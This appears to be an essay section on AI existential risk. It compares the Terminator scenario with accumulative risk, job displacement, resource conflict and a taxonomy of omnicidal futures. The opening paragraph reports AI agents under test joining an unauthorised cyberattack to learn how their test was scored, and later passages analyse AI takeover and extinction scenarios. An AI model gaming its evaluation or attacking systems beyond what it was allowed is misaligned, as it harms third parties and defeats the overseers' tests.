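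METR reported that about 700 AI agents being tested at OpenAI joined an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Agents can therefore do harm that nobody asked for while pursuing an ordinary goal. The incident does not show that AI systems want to destroy humanity or could survive without it.

Only some arguments for existential risk from AI involve a sudden attack like Skynet's. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes decisive risk, where one abrupt event overwhelms humanity, from accumulative risk, where smaller harms gradually weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock. For example, a country might lose a reliable press to fake news, its savings to fraud and its spare electricity to data centres. A cyberattack it would once have survived might then bring down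 its government.

The scenario also doesn't depend on metal skeletons. Skynet's first attack uses missiles that people built and relies on the Russians to do much of the killing. A real system might act through hired people, hacked equipment or ordinary military drones. It would need robots to maintain it only after people were gone, so machines' ability to build copies of themselves matters much more for surviving human extinction than for causing it.

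Skynet also learns "at a geometric rate". Rapid self-improvement would leave people less time to notice a problem and respond, which strengthens most of the arguments. But a system might already be dangerous with the abilities its makers gave it, or if somebody used it to do harm. The Sienickis think that even fairly limited systems can be hard to control if companies deploy enough of them or use them for important enough decisions.

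Most of the film's details are therefore unnecessary to an argument for extinction by AI. The argument still needs a very capable system with a goal, either its own or its user's, that conflicts with human survival. It also needs a reason to think that everybody's attempts to stop the system would fail.

### The dispute over the comparison

Many people who worry about AI dislike the comparison with *The Terminator*. On the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021, Kelsey Piper called it ridiculous to imagine robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about superintelligent AI long before most researchers took it seriously, complained in 2018 about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said nobody sensible thinks that computers will spontaneously start wanting to be nasty.

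skluug replies that these critics are thinking of the wrong film. In *The Matrix*, a program angrily calls humanity a plague, whereas Skynet only defends itself. Denying the resemblance can also confuse an audience, if the speaker insists that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines killing everybody.

Other objections are stronger, and skluug accepts several of them. Time travel is silly. The film also shows a fairly even fight, whereas people would probably have no chance against a superintelligent machine, so "worse than Terminator" might be more accurate.

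Many researchers also expect a different kind of disaster. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued in *Vox* that an AI disaster would be creepier than *The Terminator*, relying on two scenarios by the safety researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he meant control over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

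Part of the dispute is about publicity. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how a comet's collision with Jupiter and two films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, helped win support for tracking asteroids. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, Matthew Yglesias likes the comparison with the Terminator films but admits that most people remember them for a time-travelling android who gets into fights. A reader quoted in *followup on terminator* thinks that engineers and policy professionals respond better to "no, not like Terminator", so telling everybody to stop saying that is too broad. This seems right, but it is only about what to tell each audience, not whether the danger is real.

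Sceptics about the danger itself also bring up fiction. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts the fear of an armed AI wiping out humanity among the overestimated risks, and argues that fiction has fundamentally shaped what people expect from AI. But a fear that comes from fiction can still be justified, since many people learned about asteroid impacts from films and those impacts are a real danger. The paper's better objection is that faster computers do not by themselves cause runaway growth in machine intelligence, which evidence could settle because it is a claim about the mechanism.

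### How the scenario differs from displacement

The table compares the war in the films with what happened to people such as the telephone operators.

| | Ordinary displacement | Terminator scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses it** | Employers and customers, usually to save money | The machines, against the wishes of almost everybody |
| **What people lose** | A job, or the value of a skill | Their lives |
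| **How fast it happens** | Decades across a whole trade, though a single workplace can change overnight | Hours for the first attack, then years of war |
| **Whether people can adapt** | Often, by learning other work, though some never recover their old pay | Only by hiding or fighting |
| **Whether people can reverse it** | Usually, at a cost, while somebody still has the skill | Only by defeating the machines, and the dead stay dead |
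| **Whether the machines depend on people** | Yes, for design, repairs, electricity and customers | Hardly at all once the factories run themselves |

Danaher's point about pace and adaptability applies to displacement, where people are still alive to adapt. It is not much use for extinction, because neither a slower attack nor retraining would help people whom Skynet meant to kill.

Displacement can still lead towards extinction. In *Terminator 2*, the government hands over its defences voluntarily because computers have done so well in its bombers, and each step probably looked sensible at the time. Displacement also becomes harder to reverse over time. A country that replaced its surgeons last year could hire them back, but one whose last surgeon retired forty years ago would have to start again from textbooks.

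### Needed or not, alive or extinct

To relate obsolescence to extinction, suppose people are "needed" if industry, including the machines, could not keep running without human work. They may be needed or not, and alive or extinct, which gives four combinations.

| | People alive | People extinct |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed** | The world of 2026, where people run the mines, power stations and chip factories | An engineered plague kills everybody, and the machines stop when the power fails |
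| **Not needed** | Machines do all the work, and people live on what the machines produce | Machines run everything and cover the last farmland with solar panels |

A species can go extinct without becoming obsolete, as the plague shows, and it can become obsolete without going extinct, like the people living on the machines' output. Animals provide real examples of both. Hunters valued Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, for its meat and wiped it out within about thirty years of its discovery in 1741. American horses lost most of their work to engines, but several million are alive today, largely because people enjoy riding them.

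However, something can be neither necessary nor sufficient for a disaster and still make it more likely. Many smokers never get lung cancer and some people who have never smoked do, but smoking is its main cause. So the grid does not rule out that people would be in more danger once machines could manage without them.

Obsolescence and extinction are different events. Danaher remarks in a footnote that everybody eventually loses every ability by dying, but that this should not count as obsolescence, "since one must still exist in order to count as obsolescent". A type of clock can be obsolete when none are left, as in Samuel Butler's letter, but a dead clockmaker is not obsolete. If people became obsolete and then died out, they would be unnecessary but still alive for some period. Anyone who predicts that obsolescence would lead to extinction has to explain what would go wrong during that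 period.

### The missing premises

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview show. A later version covers 493 episodes, up to March 2026. The guests are no random sample, but they include many of the best-known people on both sides of the debate. Seven of the arguments, from six guests, predict that AI will make humans obsolete and succeed them. They share roughly these steps:

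1. AI systems match or surpass human thinking in most areas.
2. People no longer contribute anything unique and become a bottleneck.
3. The systems copy themselves and operate independently, or are simply the next stage of development.
4. AI takes over the dominant role on Earth, leaving people "marginalized or obsolete".

Truong and colleagues list this scenario under existential risk, but nobody dies in it. It leads to extinction only if three more premises hold. People must depend on something that the machines or their owners want for themselves, such as land. Whoever controls the machines must be too hostile or indifferent to people to leave it to them. And people must be unable to keep it by force, law or bargaining.

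A more common argument on the podcast, which Truong and colleagues found fourteen times among twelve guests, comes closer to providing these premises. In that argument, a superintelligent system acquires resources to pursue its own goals, and most possible goals have no place for humans. The argument neither mentions obsolescence nor needs it, because a machine with such goals would be just as dangerous if everyone still had a job. The range of possible goals is also weak evidence about which ones a machine will have, since engineers do not pick them at random. Builders can make houses even though most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses. The argument therefore has to assume that training an AI gives its makers much less control over the result than builders have.

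#### Conflict over resources

Whether machines would compete with people for land depends on how much energy the machines need. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland. If solar panels on all of it averaged 40 watts per square metre, allowing for nights and winters, they would supply 640 terawatts, about thirty times humanity's current energy use. Panels across the Sahara could supply more than half that amount without using any cropland, so machines with modest energy needs would have little reason to take farmland.

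Suppose the machines began by using as much energy as humanity does now and doubled their use every year, about the rate Davidson and Hadshar consider possible for robots. In just over four years, they would need more energy than solar panels covering the Sahara could supply. In under six, they would need more than panels covering the Sahara and all cropland could supply. They might turn to nuclear fusion or build in space instead. Even then, abundance would prevent conflict only as long as supply grew faster than the machines' demand, though one podcast guest expected superintelligence to create so much abundance that conflicts would fade.

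#### Indifference or hostility

Several of the hopeful guests said that AI would have no motive to threaten people, because the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, whereas people design AI. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of hostile machines, but a much weaker answer to the fear of indifferent ones. A combine harvester has no evolved drives, yet it kills mice in the wheat. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane suggest that a vastly superior intelligence might treat people as people treat ants, without any wish to fight them. Such indifference could still be dangerous, since people kill ants when they clear land for building.

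On the other hand, keeping people alive might be very cheap for a rich machine economy. Today's economy supports eight billion people, most of whom have enough to eat. If machines made it a thousand times larger, supporting everyone at today's standard would take about 0.1 percent of its output, as long as food and land did not become much more expensive. Whoever controlled the machines would only need to care slightly about people to spend that much. But slight concern is not always enough. Most people want rhinoceroses to survive and would give up a little to save them, yet two of the five species are close to extinction.

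#### Inability to resist

The films are the least useful here because the humans in them resist quite well. People who had become unnecessary would have no leverage from striking or refusing to serve, but they might still own property or have allies among the machines. Two podcast guests thought AI systems with conflicting interests would hold one another in check, but rival powers have often done this without doing much to protect the people living between them.

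Killing everybody is also much harder than defeating everybody. People live on islands, in mountains and at research stations, and some could survive the end of organised society. The Sienickis therefore want an argument for extinction to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. They describe a path that begins with the original hazard and leads through harmful effects, their spread, failed intervention, a catastrophe for civilisation and failed recovery to an irreversible outcome.

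They give no probabilities for the six transitions, but an invented example shows why each one needs its own evidence. If each has a 70 percent chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the chance that all six happen is 0.7^6, or about 12 percent. Other paths to the same outcome would add to the total, so a long path doesn't prove safety. But evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster supports only some of the six transitions.

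One argument, made on a podcast, is that superintelligent AI will arrive before AI that could survive without human infrastructure. If such an AI brought down civilisation, it would die out while some people lived on. This gives a clever AI a good reason not to attack early, although a less careful one might do so anyway. The argument no longer holds once machines can maintain and reproduce themselves.

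Becoming unnecessary could make human extinction more likely mainly because a selfish machine that no longer needed power station crews would lose its reason to keep them alive. That alone would not give it a reason to kill them. Whether people survived would then depend on what else the machines, or those who controlled them, wanted.

### Routes by which nearly everybody might die

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans, by who, if anyone, intends them. The first category covers unintended omnicides, and the other four cover those intended by a state, an institution such as a company, an individual, or an AI. Every case fits at least one category, and a case that fits several is placed in the first of them in this order. The *Terminator* scenario belongs in the AI category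 because Skynet intends the killing, so it represents only one of the five routes.

The unintentional scenario starts as ordinary displacement. Language models take over business correspondence and robots become common assistants. People make friends with them, and some countries give robots legal rights. The robots then join the workforce as legal persons and soon do nearly all valuable work. They also become most of the customers and voters. Farming earns less than solar panels, so food runs short, and police-like machines kill those who protest violently. Most of the remaining people starve within a few years after the world gives up agriculture.

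This story includes each missing premise. People and machines both want farmland, the moral case for preserving humanity has little political influence, and people are too few and too poor to resist. Giving machines the vote probably does the most damage, because otherwise people could pass a law to protect farms. Robots also start taking over ordinary work in 2027 and almost everything else in 2030, and a slower version would give people more time to object. Critch and Tsimerman offer the story as a possibility rather than a forecast.

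Obsolescence plays a smaller part in the stories about intentional killing. In the story about states, robots make countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose from war. The countries program drones to attack automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and one attack sets off another until the war has killed almost everybody. Governments no longer need people as soldiers or trading partners, which removes two restraints on war, but they still choose to treat each other as enemies.

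In the story about companies, robotics firms no longer depend on the outside economy and come into conflict with their own governments. One firm vaccinates its staff and then releases a deadly germ. Machines that need no outside workers help the firm fight, but the germ kills people whether or not they are useful. In the story about individuals, simulated worlds make mass murder a popular game, and some people start to want to do it in reality, which wouldn't require their victims to be obsolete.

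"Almost all" is an important qualification. If 99.9 percent of humanity died, about eight million people would remain, roughly the population of New York City. That would be a catastrophe, but the species could recover if the survivors had food and were not isolated from one another. The Sienickis distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment and from irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. Obsolescence leads most easily to disempowerment, because it weakens people's bargaining power.

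Critch and Tsimerman leave out falling birth rates because they are concerned with killing. Yet falling birth rates may be the route to extinction that best fits the idea of humans becoming obsolete. Suppose people came to prefer machines as companions and each couple had only one child on average. Each generation would be about half the size of the last, and eight billion people would dwindle to one after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. This would require no hostility, but people would have centuries to change their minds, and those who most wanted children would leave the most descendants.

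### Whether machine successors would count

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the question of whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but computer emulations of people kept running. Under the definition used here, humanity would be extinct, as with Moravec's operation. But many people would want to know whether anything had replaced humanity before deciding how bad this was.

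The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who wrote the history *Human Extinction* (2023), distinguishes several kinds of extinction. In terminal extinction, our species disappears for good. In final extinction, it also leaves no successors. If humans died out and intelligent machines carried on, the extinction would be terminal but not final. Torres also describes normative extinction, where successors exist but lack something we consider essential. Machines that wrote symphonies and explored the galaxy but felt nothing might be an example.

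Guests on the podcast disagree about whether such a succession would be good. Truong and colleagues found four who hoped that AI could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died. Two others also expected machines to outlast people, but saw this as a reason for pessimism. Such a disagreement about values is unusual. Most of the podcast's disagreements over existential risk were about what would happen or how, and only about 11 percent came from differences in values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagreed about whether anyone could control advanced AI, but both assumed that extinction was unacceptable.

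In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), the philosopher Eric Dietrich argued that extinction would be the right choice for humans. People are driving other species to extinction, he wrote, and they lie, steal, rape and murder. He thought much of this behaviour came from evolution, so education could not cure it. But because people have also produced art and science, he thought it would be wrong simply to disappear. He proposed building "Homo sapiens 2.0", a race of machines with only the good parts of human nature, after which humans would "exit, stage left". One of his headings comes from Jonathan Swift's satire about eating babies, but he seems to mean the argument seriously.

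Dietrich considers the objection that such machines would find the universe dull. They would inherit a complete scientific outlook and know thunder only as a shock wave, so they might never feel the wonder that leads people to make art and discoveries. He answers that they would still face the problems of philosophy, such as why consciousness exists, which would be enough to fill them with awe. This answer holds only if the machines are conscious. If they were not, the succession would be normative extinction, with nobody left to enjoy the improvement.

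The case against education is also weak. Even if people have evolved a tendency to violence, how much they act on it varies widely. Historians estimate that England had around 20 murders a year for every 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages, compared with about one today. Evolution cannot have changed human nature that much in 600 years, so courts, schools and customs must have caused most of the decline. Machines as wise as Dietrich's might help people improve further.

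Even if machines would be better than people, it does not follow that people should die out, just as a couple who adopt an unusually kind child have no duty to leave the house. Dietrich treats humanity as a way of producing art, science and good behaviour, which a better producer could replace. On this view, the whole species becomes obsolete in the same sense as a slide rule. Anyone who agrees with Kant that people are ends in themselves will reject that view. The harm that people do to other animals is a better reason for concern, but it supports changing how people farm, fish and build much more strongly than it supports getting rid of them.
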